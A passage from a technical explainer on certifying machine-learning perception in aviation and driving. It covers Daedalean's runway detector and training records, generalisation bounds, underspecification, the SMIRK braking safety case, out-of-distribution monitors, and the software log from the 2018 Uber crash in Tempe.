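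Balduzzi and colleagues also compare the process with DO-178C, the standard for conventional airborne software. Configuration management and quality assurance carry over directly. They propose replacing source-code checks with an analysis of the network's performance, and supplementing structural coverage of the code with a report on how well the data cover the operating conditions. They divided each of three position measurements for Daedalean's images into ten intervals, giving 1,000 cells, and found images in about 700 of them. The empty cells correspond to positions that are dangerous to fly, such as a steep approach from far to one side. The percentage of cells covered depends heavily on the grid, since a single large cell would have given 100 per cent.

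### What an assessor can check

Daedalean keeps its flight recordings, datasets and trained networks in a store that allows no changes or deletions. The store computes a hash for each item, a short code that changes if the contents change, and saves it together with the hashes of the items from which developers made it. An assessor can start from the network on the aircraft and follow the hashes back to the original flights. A full training record supports several other checks:

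| Item in the record | What an assessor can verify | What stays open |
|---|---|---|
| Data version | Which images trained the network, and that no test images were among them | Whether the images represent real approaches |
| Code version | That the same software produced all the results under comparison | Whether that software has faults |
| Random seed | Whether a rerun produces the same network | How networks from other seeds would behave |
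| Settings | Whether developers followed their plan | Whether untried settings would be safer |
| Rejected models and their scores | How many attempts came before the final choice, and whether the targets changed on the way | Whether developers made attempts outside the record |
| Reasons for the choice | Whether each decision fits the results available at the time | Whether the reasons cover the risks that matter |

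The seed is the number that starts the random number generator, which sets the network's initial weights and the order of the images. Even with the same seed, a rerun on GPUs may give slightly different weights, because parallel processors can add numbers in a different order, which changes the rounding. An assessor therefore needs to agree beforehand how close a rerun must come to the original.

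Balduzzi and colleagues give a simplified account of four experiments on the runway-detection network to illustrate the reasons behind a choice. In the first, the loss (the measure of error that training reduces) fell on the training data but rose on the tuning data, a sign that the network was memorising its examples. In the second, the team used a smaller network and altered the training images more, for example in brightness and rotation. This stopped the memorising, but the loss stayed too high on both sets. In the third, varying the learning rate (the size of each weight adjustment) during training brought the two losses close together, but they still missed the target. In the fourth, more image alterations and a lower learning rate produced a network that met the target. An assessor can compare each decision with the loss curves that prompted it, and would notice if the team had lowered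 the target after the third experiment.

Daedalean's published counts leave about 22,000 images unexplained. The company had over 200,000 labelled real images from 14 airports and 30,000 synthetic ones. It used about 85 per cent for training, so roughly 35,000 remained. Six tuning sets of about 2,000 images each account for 12,000 of these. An assessor with access to the store could find out what happened to the rest.

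The largest gap is that Daedalean collected no test set for the project, to save time and money. The team instead tested on the tuning data, which it had already used to choose between networks.

### Results on familiar and unfamiliar runways

The tuning sets are still informative because they differ in how closely they resemble the training data. One contains random frames from approaches that also supplied training images, some taken a fraction of a second apart. Three contain whole approaches that the team kept out of training, at airports where it trained on other approaches. Another contains only runways absent from the training data. The table gives the error in the vanishing point's vertical position partway through training. The last column shows how often the error was within the one standard deviation the network predicted, which should happen about 68 per cent of the time.

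| Images | Median error (pixels) | Error exceeded in 5% of images (pixels) | Within predicted deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random frames | 1.6 | 16.8 | 73% |
| New approaches, Buochs (Switzerland) | 1.0 | 15.9 | 81% |
| New approaches, Florida | 1.3 | 6.4 | 54% |
| New approaches, Brno (Czech Republic) | 6.2 | 52.8 | 23% |
| New runways | 16.8 | 292.4 | 23% |

The median error on new runways was ten times that on random frames. The network also badly underestimated its errors on new runways, so the filter would give poor estimates too much weight. Balduzzi and colleagues conclude that the network had memorised some aspects of the training runways and needed further development. A developer who tested only on random frames would have missed the problem, much as one who split the German sign images at random would miss a detector's weakness on new signs.

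On 31 March 2021, Daedalean flew the system in Florida with FAA staff on board, making 18 approaches over two flights. On the first approach, to a runway with 25 approaches in the training data, guidance began 1.9 nautical miles out and stayed within 0.3 degrees of the GPS track most of the way. Seven approaches were to two runways at Vero Beach, an airport that was not in the training data. The system gave guidance on five of them, some with the sun shining into the camera. On the other two, a parallel runway came into view first and the system never locked on to the right one. It flagged its estimates as too uncertain and gave no guidance. Between airports, it briefly tracked a river with two bridges that looked like the ends of a runway.

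At dusk, the system locked on to the runway later and later. It still did so more than a nautical mile out on every landing except the last, when it did not engage. By then the light was outside the system's intended conditions, but the FAA pilots noted that they could still see the runway. The system also briefly lost the runway during sharp turns, because the onboard computer could run the first network only every 1.4 seconds. The team had not finished the out-of-distribution detector and flew without it.

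Eighteen approaches can expose problems like these but are far too few to measure the rate of a rare failure. Daedalean's network is not the only one that confuses runways. In a student project described in Carnegie Mellon University's *Methods and Results*, another network reached a detection rate of 91 per cent and a precision of 93 per cent on two public datasets. Most of its false positives involved very distant runways or a second runway at the same airport.

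### Generalisation bounds

Learning assurance is supposed to end in a guarantee about new images, and the mathematical form of such a guarantee is a generalisation bound. It limits how much worse a network can be on new images than on the images used to measure it. In the simplest version, developers test a finished network on *n* images, drawn independently from the conditions in which it will operate, and count each result as right or wrong. With a probability of at least 1 − δ,

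true error rate ≤ measured error rate + √(ln(1/δ) / 2*n*).

Here δ is the accepted risk of having drawn an unusually easy test set. With δ at 1 per cent and a measured error rate of 2 per cent, the bound gives:

| Independent test images | Margin (percentage points) | True error rate at most |
|---|---|---|
| 14 | 41 | 43% |
| 2,000 | 3.4 | 5.4% |
| 10,000 | 1.5 | 3.5% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.15 | 2.15% |

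Halving the margin takes four times as many images, and a margin of one in a million would take more than 2 trillion. If the network makes no errors in the test, a sharper formula, ln(1/δ)/*n*, applies, and the same margin would take 4.6 million images.

Developers would rather calculate the bound from their training data, because they already have a lot of it. But training selected the network because it fits those images, so the bound has to hold for every network that training could have produced. If there are *M* possible networks, ln(1/δ) becomes ln(*M*/δ). Daedalean's second network has about 2.25 million weights. If each weight is stored in 32 bits, *M* is 2 to the power of 72 million. With 200,000 training images, the margin is then about 1,100 percentage points. Since no error rate can exceed 100 per cent, the bound is correct but useless. Reducing the margin to 5 points would take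 about 10 billion independent images.

Researchers have found tighter bounds by showing that a trained network is simpler than its number of weights suggests. Balduzzi and colleagues cite a 2019 bound that guarantees just over 5 per cent accuracy for an image classifier whose measured accuracy was 65 per cent. They therefore recommend bounds based on test results, and use the others only to check whether a network has memorised its training data.

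The formula with *M* also shows why the rejected models belong in the record. If developers compare 100 candidates on 10,000 tuning images and keep the best, *M* is 100 and the margin grows from 1.5 to 2.1 points. An assessor can make this correction only if the record lists all 100. The correction must be even larger if developers designed each candidate in response to earlier results, as Daedalean did.

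To calculate its own bound, Daedalean's team measured errors in units of the deviation that the network predicted, and assumed that these errors follow a bell curve. With a million test images, the true average error would almost certainly lie within 0.03 units of the measured one. The team did not have that many, so it assumed, "optimistically" in its own word, that a million images would give the same averages as its 12,000 tuning images. For 12,000 images, the same formula gives a margin of about 0.26, nearly as large as the biggest average error the team measured. The team also left out one runway on which the errors were clearly biased, so the result does not cover the kind of runway where the network did worst.

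Collecting a million images would take 46 hours of approaches, and labeling them would take 20 people about six weeks. But the images would not be independent, because Balduzzi and colleagues found that errors persist for about three seconds, or 18 frames. A million frames are therefore equivalent to only about 55,000 independent ones, and the margin increases from 0.03 to 0.12. Errors that come from a runway's appearance recur on every approach to it, so the sample size for them, as with the stop signs, is the number of different runways or airports. Daedalean's images came from 14 airports, and even if all 14 had been a random sample reserved for testing, the first row of the table would apply.

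### Networks with the same score and different behaviour

Even if a developer had enough independent test data for a tight bound, the bound would cover only conditions like those in the test. Two networks that score equally on the test can behave differently in other conditions. For example, one might locate a runway from its painted edges and another partly from the horizon. Both would work at airports on flat land, but the second might fail in a mountain valley. A training process is underspecified if it can produce many networks that differ in this way but can't be told apart by their test scores.

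D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) measured the effect in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*. They trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, on the same photographs with the same settings, changing only the random seed. On ordinary test images, the copies classified 75.9 per cent correctly on average, with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions, the average was 19.7 per cent and the standard deviation was 2.4 points, over 20 times as large. If the scores follow a bell curve, most copies fall between 15 and 24 per cent, so a good copy classifies about one and a half times as many images correctly as a poor one. On brightened images the standard deviation was only 0.3 points, and the scores on ordinary images did not indicate which change would make the copies differ more.

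More training data only partly helped. The researchers also took a larger network that others had trained on about 300 million images and adapted it 30 times with different random starts. These copies averaged 86.2 per cent on ordinary images and 55.5 per cent on pixelated ones, where the standard deviation fell to 0.8 points. On images with altered contrast, they averaged 46.2 per cent against 9.1 per cent for the smaller networks, but their standard deviation was higher, at 1.9 points against 0.8. In another example, networks for detecting eye disease varied more on photographs from a type of camera missing from the training data than on the standard test.

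This is a serious objection to training records as evidence. The records of the 50 copies would differ only in the seed and the resulting weights and scores, so an assessor could not tell from them which copy copes best with pixelated images. It is less clear how far the numbers apply to runways, because the distortions were severe and Daedalean's system is meant to work only in good visibility. Still, Daedalean's second network consists of four networks that differ only in their random starting weights, and the system averages their estimates. The team expected the four to agree closely, but they disagreed more than their actual errors warranted, which Balduzzi and colleagues say may be a sign of instability in the models.

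D'Amour and colleagues recommend stress tests designed for the application. Developers can report results separately for each subgroup, test under changed conditions, or compare pairs of inputs that differ in one respect. Daedalean used paired inputs when it blurred either the runway or everything around it. Blurring the runway caused much larger errors in almost all cases, which suggests that the network mainly uses the runway itself. A finer test showed that it also responds to the horizon. Developers could train many copies of the network and keep the one that does best on these tests, but they would then need new images to measure its performance. They are also unlikely to think of testing some conditions, such as a river with two bridges.

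An ensemble, a group of networks such as Daedalean's four, offers some protection against unlisted conditions, because strong disagreement among the networks can indicate that an image is unfamiliar. Daedalean based its out-of-distribution detector on the ensemble's combined uncertainty and tried it on tuning images mixed with false detections from earlier flights. At the chosen threshold, it apparently accepted 96.4 per cent of the real runways, and 98.6 per cent of the images it accepted were real runways. But networks with the same design and training data can make the same mistake, in which case they agree and there is no warning. Balduzzi and colleagues write that a full assessment should study whether the four networks fail in different ways, which their project did not do.

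Developers can also tighten the requirements so that fewer networks qualify. They could limit the error on each runway instead of the average error over all images, or require the estimate to stay the same when only the background changes. Such requirements can guide training as well as the final choice of network. Daedalean's limits on brightness and contrast are easy to check, but they restrict the images and don't help developers choose between networks that score equally on them.

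A good training record makes all of these remedies easier to check. It contains the complete training procedure, so an assessor can ask for ten more networks trained from new seeds and run the stress tests on each. If all ten do well, the choice of seed probably matters little under those conditions. If their results vary widely, the installed network's result is partly due to chance, and the developer has to show why it should hold in untested conditions.

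### Rules and standards in late 2026

EASA has not yet made learning assurance binding. In November 2025 it opened a consultation on its first proposed rules, which it describes as detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in response to the EU's AI Act. They cover systems that assist people or cooperate with them. Comments closed in March 2026, and EASA had yet to respond to them as of September 2026, according to *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026). A second proposal would add the general framework to the rules for each area of aviation. *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (Bailey, 2025) reported that EASA planned this proposal for 2026, but EASA had not yet issued it as of September.

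EASA also publishes a concept paper of technical guidance that applicants can use to prepare until binding rules exist. In June 2026 it released a draft of the third issue, open for comments for ten weeks. EASA says the new issue adds reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error, and extends the guidance to Level 3, its category for advanced automation. A runway detector that advises a pilot belongs to Level 1. Balduzzi and colleagues place a detector used to land an aircraft without a pilot at Levels 2 to 3.

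The industry standard is also unfinished. SAE International and EUROCAE, two bodies that write aviation standards, have been working on it since 2019 and will publish it as ARP6983 and ED-324. Balduzzi and colleagues expected it by the end of 2022. In August 2025, when EUROCAE opened the draft for comments, slides by SAE International and EUROCAE (2025) gave a target of June 2026. In December 2026, EUROCAE's *WG-114* page still lists ED-324 as a draft, with a target of 31 December. The supporting information and worked use cases are due six months later, in June 2027.

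## Validation results: the published safety case for a pedestrian braking system

An assessor needs results from the finished system as well as data checks and training records. The earlier examples have few such results, because the stop-sign detector is an illustration and Daedalean collected no test set. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (Borg, Henriksson and colleagues, 2022) presents a whole safety case for SMIRK, an emergency-braking system that runs in a simulator, and was published with the code, images and test results behind it. SMIRK's network is now several generations old, but the safety case is still unusually complete. There are few others like it, possibly because of legal caution. The industrial partners were so reluctant to put their names to anything that might imply liability that the team removed most traces of who had done what.

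### One pedestrian on an empty road

SMIRK's operational design domain (ODD) is a single-lane country road between green fields, in clear daylight with the sun overhead. The car drives at up to 70 km/h with no other traffic. There is at most one pedestrian, who stands still or moves in a straight line at a constant speed below 15 km/h. The team chose these ideal conditions so that it could produce a complete safety case, and warns against using SMIRK in a real vehicle.

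The system works in five steps:

1. A radar tracks an object ahead, and conventional software calculates the time to collision. If this is under 4 seconds, the next step begins. At 70 km/h, the car covers 78 metres in that time.
2. A small version of the YOLO detector, with about 7.5 million parameters, looks for a pedestrian in the latest camera image.
3. If it finds one, an out-of-distribution detector checks whether the contents of the box resemble the training data.
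4. A few fixed rules reject impossible results, such as a pedestrian in mid-air.
5. The car brakes at full power.

The out-of-distribution detector can only cancel detections, not add them. It can therefore prevent "ghost braking", when the car brakes for something that is not a pedestrian, but it can also make the system miss real pedestrians. The team rated a missed pedestrian as the more severe hazard, but one the driver can usually control by braking. It rated ghost braking as less severe, though possibly fatal, and almost impossible for the driver to control.

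### The six stages of AMLAS

The team followed AMLAS, a method from the University of York. Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues (2021), in *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*, divide the work on a learned component into six stages, and list the documents, datasets and results ("artefacts") that belong to each. Sorted by stage, SMIRK's 34 artefacts are:

| Stage | Artefacts | Main contents for SMIRK |
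|---|---|---|
| 1. Scope | 7 | Descriptions of the system and its ODD, and the safety requirements that fall to the learned component |
| 2. Requirements | 4 | Measurable limits on errors, and a formal review of them |
| 3. Data | 9 | Data requirements, three datasets, a log of how the team generated them, and checks |
| 4. Model learning | 5 | The trained network, a development log and internal test results |
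| 5. Verification | 4 | Results and a log from independent testers |
| 6. Deployment | 5 | Test drives in the simulator, and a log of known erroneous behaviour |

Twelve of the 34 artefacts are arguments. Each stage has a template, which sets out the claims to make and the evidence each one needs, and a completed version for this system. The top claim is that the component meets its assigned safety requirements in the defined environment. This claim explicitly assumes that an earlier analysis of the whole vehicle got those requirements right. A developer can therefore produce all 34 artefacts and still have requirements that are too lenient.

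Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues (2025) have since changed the method slightly. In *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems*, they replace the log of erroneous behaviour with a log of deployment assumptions, such as the type of sensor and the inputs developers expect, so that a monitor can check them while the system runs. They cite SMIRK as impartial evidence of the method's benefits and limitations, and list how to choose precise metrics for safety requirements as an open question.

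The SMIRK team took most of its requirements from the pedestrian-crossing work of Gauerhof and colleagues, and its main accuracy threshold, 93 per cent, from an example in the AMLAS guidance. The team confirmed by experiment that the threshold suited SMIRK, but did not derive it from an acceptable number of collisions.

### Eight figures on 616 paths

The team generated all its images by script, using eight human figures from the simulator's catalogue. Each figure walks or runs the same 616 paths in front of a stationary car:

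- 560 paths cross the road, combining 2 directions, 4 speeds, 7 angles and 10 distances.
- 56 paths run along the road, combining 2 directions, 4 speeds and 7 positions across its width.

This gives 8 × 616 = 4,928 pedestrian scenarios. Another 100 show simple shapes crossing the road, which the car should not brake for. The camera takes 10 images a second, and the simulator labels each one exactly, so there are no overlooked pedestrians as in the public datasets. The team reviewed the data against the same four criteria as in the stop-sign example, and divided the figures as follows:

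| Use | Human figures | Shapes |
|---|---|---|
| Training and tuning | Man in casual clothes, woman in business casual, man in business clothes | Cylinder |
| Internal tests | Woman in casual clothes, man in business casual | Sphere, cone |
| Final test | Woman in business clothes, child, male construction worker | Cube, pyramid |

No pedestrian figure appears in more than one data set, and engineers from a different company ran SMIRK's final test. However, the new figures in that test follow the same paths, along the same road, as those in training. Paterson and colleagues recommend that final test data over-represent realistic cases that are likely to cause problems.

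### The cost of the out-of-distribution detector

The final test has 208,884 images, of which 158,066 count towards the limits for objects within 80 metres. The table compares the network alone with the network plus the out-of-distribution detector.

| Requirement | Limit | Network alone | With detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct detections within 80 m | at least 93% | 96.1% | 94.4% |
| Missed pedestrians within 50 m | at most 7% | 0.18% (165) | 3.2% (2,927) |
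| False positives per image within 80 m | at most 0.1% | 0.21% (330) | 0.015% (23) |
| Five-image sequences with two or more misses, within 80 m | at most 1% as written, 3% in the results | 0.13% | 2.3% |

The network alone fails the limit on false positives. With the detector it passes, but it misses almost 18 times as many pedestrians within 50 metres. (One table in the paper misprints the 2,927 as 2,972, which is the number of misses within 80 metres.)

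The limit on sequences is based on Gauerhof and colleagues' rule of at most one miss in five frames. SMIRK's written requirement allows 1 per cent of sequences to break the rule, but the results table allows 3 per cent. With the detector, SMIRK meets the 3 per cent limit but not the 1 per cent limit.

The detector is an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image to a much smaller set of numbers and then rebuilds the image from them. Because it was trained only on the training set, it should rebuild similar images well and unfamiliar ones badly. SMIRK averages the squared difference between the original and rebuilt pixels, and rejects the box if the result exceeds 0.004. For pixel values from 0 to 1, if every pixel is off by 0.05, the error is 0.0025 and the box passes, but if every pixel is off by 0.08, the error is 0.0064 and SMIRK does not brake.

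The autoencoder rejected every cube and pyramid. In total it removed 307 false positives within 80 metres and added 2,762 misses, or nine misses for each false positive. All the additional misses were within 50 metres, a distance that the car covers in 2.6 seconds at top speed. They also fell very unevenly on the three figures:

| Figure | Misses, network alone | Misses with detector |
|---|---|---|
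| Woman in business clothes | 74 | 87 |
| Construction worker | 54 | 2,600 |
| Child | 4,126 | 4,329 |

The construction worker accounts for 92 per cent of the additional misses, perhaps because his clothes look least like those in the training data. The figures all follow the same paths, so about a third of the close images should show him. His miss rate within 50 metres would then be about 9 per cent, above the limit of 7 per cent. Borg and colleagues checked the limits separately for the child, whom they considered the most troublesome case, but not for the construction worker, even though road workers are among the people most likely to be standing in a road.

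Once SMIRK rejects an object in operation, it ignores that object permanently, so later images cannot correct a wrong rejection. This policy assumes that the scene only ever contains one object. The team also had to switch the detector off for objects closer than 10 metres, where it could not reliably tell cylinders from people.

This drawback did not appear in the internal tests, where the detector removed 431 false positives within 80 metres and added only 20 misses. The difference is largely due to which figures the team assigned to each set. If the construction worker had been among the training figures, the final test results might have looked just as good.

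Accepting more misses to avoid ghost braking can be reasonable when an attentive driver is there to brake, but it would be much harder to justify in a driverless car. Even for SMIRK, the safety case doesn't estimate how often either hazard would occur on a road, so it can't show that this trade-off reduces the total risk. The false positive rate also depends on how many shapes the test includes. In the slice results, only 24 of the 330 false positives came from images of people, so with fewer pyramids the network might have passed without the detector.

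### What the average hides

The team reported its results for the whole test set and for eight slices, which it chose for technical reasons or for fairness. These are the detection rates for the most informative ones:

| Slice | Images | Network alone | With detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole test set | 208,884 | 97.9% | 96.5% |
| Within 50 m | 92,028 | 99.8% | 96.6% |
| Partly hidden | 1,031 | 84.0% | 78.1% |
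| Women | 69,291 | 99.9% | 99.9% |
| Men (the construction worker) | 69,292 | 99.9% | 96.2% |
| Children | 69,301 | 93.9% | 93.6% |

Partly hidden pedestrians make up 0.5 per cent of the images. If the network had missed them all, its overall detection rate would have dropped only from 97.9 to 97.5 per cent. On its own, the network missed 165 partly hidden pedestrians and 165 pedestrians within 50 metres. These are probably the same images, in which case every close pedestrian that the network missed was partly hidden.

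"Partly hidden" here refers only to people whose box touches the edge of the image because they are entering or leaving the camera's view. The ODD has no other cars, so nobody is hidden behind a parked one. The 84 per cent is therefore not an estimate of how well the network would detect a person stepping out between vehicles.

A slice can also mislead if it combines easy and hard images. Children have the lowest detection rate after partly hidden pedestrians, but 4,035 of the detector's 4,329 misses for children were more than 80 metres away, beyond the range the requirements cover. Within 80 metres, the system found the child in 99.4 per cent of images. The construction worker has a higher overall detection rate than the child, 96.2 per cent compared with 93.6, but his misses are at close range. This difference is visible only when the results are broken down by both appearance and distance,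 and the team reported that breakdown only for the child.

### How much 208,884 images can show

The 202,712 test images with pedestrians come from 1,848 scenarios (3 × 616), each of which contributes about 110 images taken a tenth of a second apart. Borg and colleagues write that apart from moving clouds, there is "barely any variation" in the simulated scenes. The overall rates are therefore less precise than they would be if all the test images were independent.

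Misses tended to occur together in the same image sequence. With the detector, the system missed 1.95 per cent of pedestrians within 80 metres. If those misses were independent, 0.37 per cent of five-image sequences would contain two or more. The measured share was 2.3 per cent, six times as high. For the network alone, the measured share was about 70 times that expected if misses were independent.

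Survey statisticians have a formula for the number of independent observations that a grouped sample is worth:

effective number = *n* / (1 + (*m* − 1)ρ)

Here *n* is the number of images, *m* is the number in each group, and ρ is the correlation between results in the same group. It is 0 if they are unrelated and 1 if they are always the same. The correlations in this table are only illustrative:

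| Assumption | Images per group | Correlation | Effective number |
|---|---|---|---|
| All images independent | – | 0 | 202,712 |
| Images in the same scenario are related | 110 | 0.5 | about 3,700 |
| Images of the same figure are slightly related | 67,571 | 0.01 | about 300 |

Even a very weak correlation matters when the groups are large. Filming the same three figures for longer would hardly help, because *m* would grow along with *n*.

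As with stop signs and airports, the sample size for errors that depend on appearance is the number of different subjects, which is three in this case. If the autoencoder wrongly rejected one in ten kinds of clothing, a test with three randomly chosen figures would miss the problem 73 per cent of the time (0.9³). SMIRK's final test happened to include a figure that exposed such a weakness, but the test can't show how common the weakness is among other kinds of clothing.

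The simulated data also leave out most things a detector could mistake for a person. A camera on a real road sees posts, bushes and animals, but SMIRK's images contain only what a developer adds. Borg and colleagues had to add cylinders to the training data before the network could tell people from simple shapes. They call it an open question how to specify such negative examples for simulated data.

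### Twenty-five test drives

The team then tested the complete system by driving the simulated car towards a pedestrian. The team varied six features: the pedestrian's starting position (3 options), distance (3), appearance (6), speed (3) and direction (5), and the speed of the car (3). These give 2,430 combinations, of which it selected 25.

The safety case used pairwise testing, which selects a small set of tests that includes every pair of options at least once. For example, one test should combine a child with a fast car, and another a child with a long distance. This works well if failures usually depend on one or two features, but it can miss a failure that depends on three, such as one that occurs only when a construction worker walks away from a fast car. There are 1,062 possible combinations of three options, and 25 tests can include at most 500 of them.

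The 25 published tests cover only 21 of the 30 possible pairs of six appearances and five directions, although Borg and colleagues state that they cover every pair. Covering all 30 would take at least 30 tests, because each test can include only one pair. Some gaps may be deliberate, because a person walking along the roadside would never be in the car's path. But a construction worker walking down the middle of the road would be in its path, and no test has him moving straight towards the car or straight away from it.

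SMIRK braked in all 25 tests, as soon as the time to collision fell below 4 seconds. Two tests still ended in a collision:

- A woman started 20 metres from the car and ran towards it while it was travelling at 16 metres per second. The car hit her at 15.99 metres per second.
- Another woman started 15 metres away and walked diagonally towards the car, which slowed from 11 to 3.11 metres per second before it hit her.

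The team counted both tests as passed because the criterion was that SMIRK starts to brake. The short distance easily explains the second collision. The results do not show why the car lost almost no speed before the first. The car and the runner had about a second before they met, and full braking in that time would normally reduce a car's speed by several metres per second.

Thirteen further tests used simple shapes, and SMIRK braked for none of the shapes. The team also repeated all 38 tests with random changes of up to 10 per cent in the numerical values, and SMIRK passed again. The repeats show whether small changes matter, but they add no new combinations. Four of the 25 pedestrian tests used the construction worker, and SMIRK detected him immediately each time, so the test drives did not reveal the problem found in the image results. Even if the 25 tests had been a random sample of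 all possible encounters, a perfect record would still allow a failure rate of up to 17 per cent, at 99 per cent confidence.

### Filling slices with real images

Borg and colleagues could generate as many images as they liked for each slice, but developers who test on real roads have to find them in recordings, where most images are easy. In *Do Not Forget the Obvious RISC*, Hüger (2026) proposes a way to choose which images to examine when there is time for only a few. A language model suggests risky conditions, and engineers review them and turn them into slices. A slice gets a higher weight if a miss would have severe consequences, if the condition is common or hard for the detector, or if good average results would encourage too much trust. An image's score is the sum of its slices' weights. For example, an image with small pedestrians (0.15), a crowd (0.08) and a person possibly hidden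 by a vehicle (0.23) scores 0.46.

Hüger tried this on 1,000 images from a public driving dataset, using a very small YOLO detector. Of the 200 highest-scoring images, 98.5 per cent belonged to a risk slice and contained at least one missed pedestrian, compared with 34.0 per cent of 200 random images.

Much of this increase follows from the definition. Only 366 of the 1,000 images had a score above zero, so a random sample could be expected to reach at most about 37 per cent. The detector missed someone in nearly every image that belonged to a risk slice, however the image was chosen. It was also weak, missing 95.5 per cent of all pedestrians in the random sample. The experiment shows that selecting images by score yields more images from the chosen slices, but a detector with fewer failures would be a harder test of whether the scores find the failures that matter.

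Scoring images does not fill gaps in the recorded data. The 1,000 images included about two at night and three with glare, and the selected 200 included none with glare. Hüger proposes publishing the results with a list of the slices that have too few images to support a conclusion. For SMIRK, this would mean reporting that the partly hidden pedestrians were only three figures at the edge of the image. The tags are also imperfect because some come from a detector's own output. If that detector misses a small pedestrian, the image may be left out of the slice for small pedestrians.

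### Out-of-distribution detectors on other data

SMIRK's autoencoder handled a few plain shapes on an empty road. Later experiments with more varied images have given mixed results. In *FindMeIfYouCan*, Montoya, Gomez-Villa and colleagues (2025) tested about a dozen methods for finding unknown objects. They applied the methods to object detectors, some trained on driving images, and showed the detectors everyday photographs of objects that were absent from the training data. On average, the methods found only 3 to 9 per cent of these objects, depending on the type of method.

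The main reason is that these methods, like SMIRK's, examine only the boxes that the object detector has already drawn. In an earlier benchmark, detectors trained on driving images drew no boxes in 40 to 59 per cent of the photographs with unknown objects. The usual scores exclude those photographs. If a detector misses 90 of 100 unknown objects and the monitor correctly flags the other 10, the monitor can still get a perfect score. The photographs were very different from road scenes, so the percentages may not apply to debris on a motorway, but the scoring would have the same flaw there.

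Pixel-by-pixel methods avoid this flaw. *Out-of-Distribution Segmentation in Autonomous Driving* (Shoeb, Nowzad and Gottschalk, 2025) reviews their use for finding obstacles on the road. *Uncertainty-Aware Likelihood Ratio Estimation for Pixel-Wise Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) describes a typical test. Researchers train the method on street scenes with objects pasted in from everyday photographs, then test it on images with animals, unusual vehicles, boxes and debris. They set the threshold so that the method flags 95 per cent of the pixels in unknown objects, and measure what share of ordinary pixels it also flags. Wrongly flagging 1 per cent of a two-megapixel image would mean about 20,000 pixels.

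Ordinary objects can trigger false alarms of this kind, which would make driving impractical if the car braked for every one. *Neural Distribution Prior for LiDAR Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) reports that two established methods labelled tree trunks as unknown objects in laser-scanner data from forests, a mistake that the paper's own method avoided.

Unfamiliarity is also a poor guide to whether a detector has missed someone. In *Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction*, Zimmermann, Holzbach and Lerch (2026) used monitors to reject images in which a YOLO detector had probably overlooked a person. On ordinary photographs, the detector found 64.3 per cent of people. In the images that three standard out-of-distribution monitors accepted, it found 65.1 to 65.5 per cent, so these monitors made almost no difference. Detectors miss people who are small or half hidden, even though such people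 are familiar in everyday photographs.

Zimmermann and colleagues therefore trained a monitor on the detector's failures. It compares the detector's internal signals with those of a large general-purpose vision network and warns when they disagree in ways that accompany a missed person. With this monitor, the detection rate among accepted images rose to 84.5 per cent, at a false-alarm rate of 5 per cent. The improvement was smaller in photographs with rain, snow or fog, which were not in its training data. There the rate rose from 66.1 to 71.4 per cent, while the standard detectors reached 67.3 to 68.3 per cent. The monitor also has to run a second large network on every image, and the researchers have not yet measured the delay this would cause in a moving vehicle.

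## A case nobody specified: the 2018 Uber crash in Tempe

SMIRK's tests mostly measured whether a network detects a pedestrian. A car can detect a pedestrian and still hit them if the rest of the software handles the detection badly. On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test vehicle belonging to Uber's Advanced Technologies Group killed Elaine Herzberg, aged 49, as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. This was the first recorded death of a pedestrian in a collision with a self-driving car. *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) report on the crash, includes a log of the software's output in the last seconds before the crash.

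The vehicle was a Volvo XC90 to which Uber had added a lidar (a laser scanner), eight radars and eleven cameras. It drove itself around a mapped 11.2-mile loop while an operator employed by Uber sat in the driver's seat to watch the road and take over in an emergency. The road was dry and had street lighting. Herzberg was crossing from the central median, 380 feet (116 metres) from the nearest crosswalk.

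### How the software predicted movement

Uber's software handled each object in five steps:

1. The sensors detected the object, and the software tracked its position.
2. The software classified it as a vehicle, a pedestrian, a bicycle or "other".
3. The class usually determined a goal. A vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane, for example, would normally get the goal of following that lane. "Other" objects got no goal, and the software treated them as stationary.
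4. The software predicted a path from the goal and the object's past positions. If the class had just changed, it ignored all positions from before the change.
5. If the predicted path crossed the car's own, the car slowed down or steered away.

The software also assigned no goal to pedestrians away from a crosswalk. It could still predict from their measured speed that they would cross, but only if it continuously classified them as pedestrians, and it never classified Herzberg as one.

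| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | Class | Predicted path and response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44.3 | Vehicle (radar) | No path |
| 5.2 | 44.6 | Other (lidar, as in all later rows) | Stationary |
| 4.2 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 44.7 | Alternates between vehicle and other | Alternates between stationary and along the left lane |
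| 2.6 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
| 1.5 | 43.8 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane; the car plans to steer around it |
| 1.2 | 43.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane; steering around it is no longer possible, and a one-second delay begins |
| 0.2 | 40.5 | Bicycle | In the car's lane; the delay ends, an alarm sounds and the car plans to slow gradually |
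| 0.02 | 39.0 | – | The operator turns the wheel, which switches the system off |

The car hit Herzberg at 39 mph (63 km/h), and the operator braked 0.7 seconds later. The car had slowed somewhat before the impact, but mainly because it was approaching a planned right turn.

She was about 3 metres from the median kerb 5.6 seconds before the impact and about 6 metres from it at 3.9 seconds, when she had just entered the left lane, so she was moving at about 1.8 metres per second. The car's lane began about 10 metres from the kerb. At a constant speed she would reach it roughly 1.5 seconds before the impact, which is when she did. The positions are approximate, but software that extended her path in a straight line could have predicted the danger nearly four seconds ahead without knowing what she was.

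### Separating the causes

Several faults combined, and they lay in different parts of the system:

| Fault | Where it lay | What could have revealed it |
|---|---|---|
| The class kept changing and was never "pedestrian" | Classifier | Tests on recordings of people pushing bicycles |
| Each change of class discarded the past positions | Written logic | Code review, or a test with an artificial object that changes class |
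| No goal of crossing away from a crosswalk | Requirements | Comparing the requirements with what operators saw on the road |
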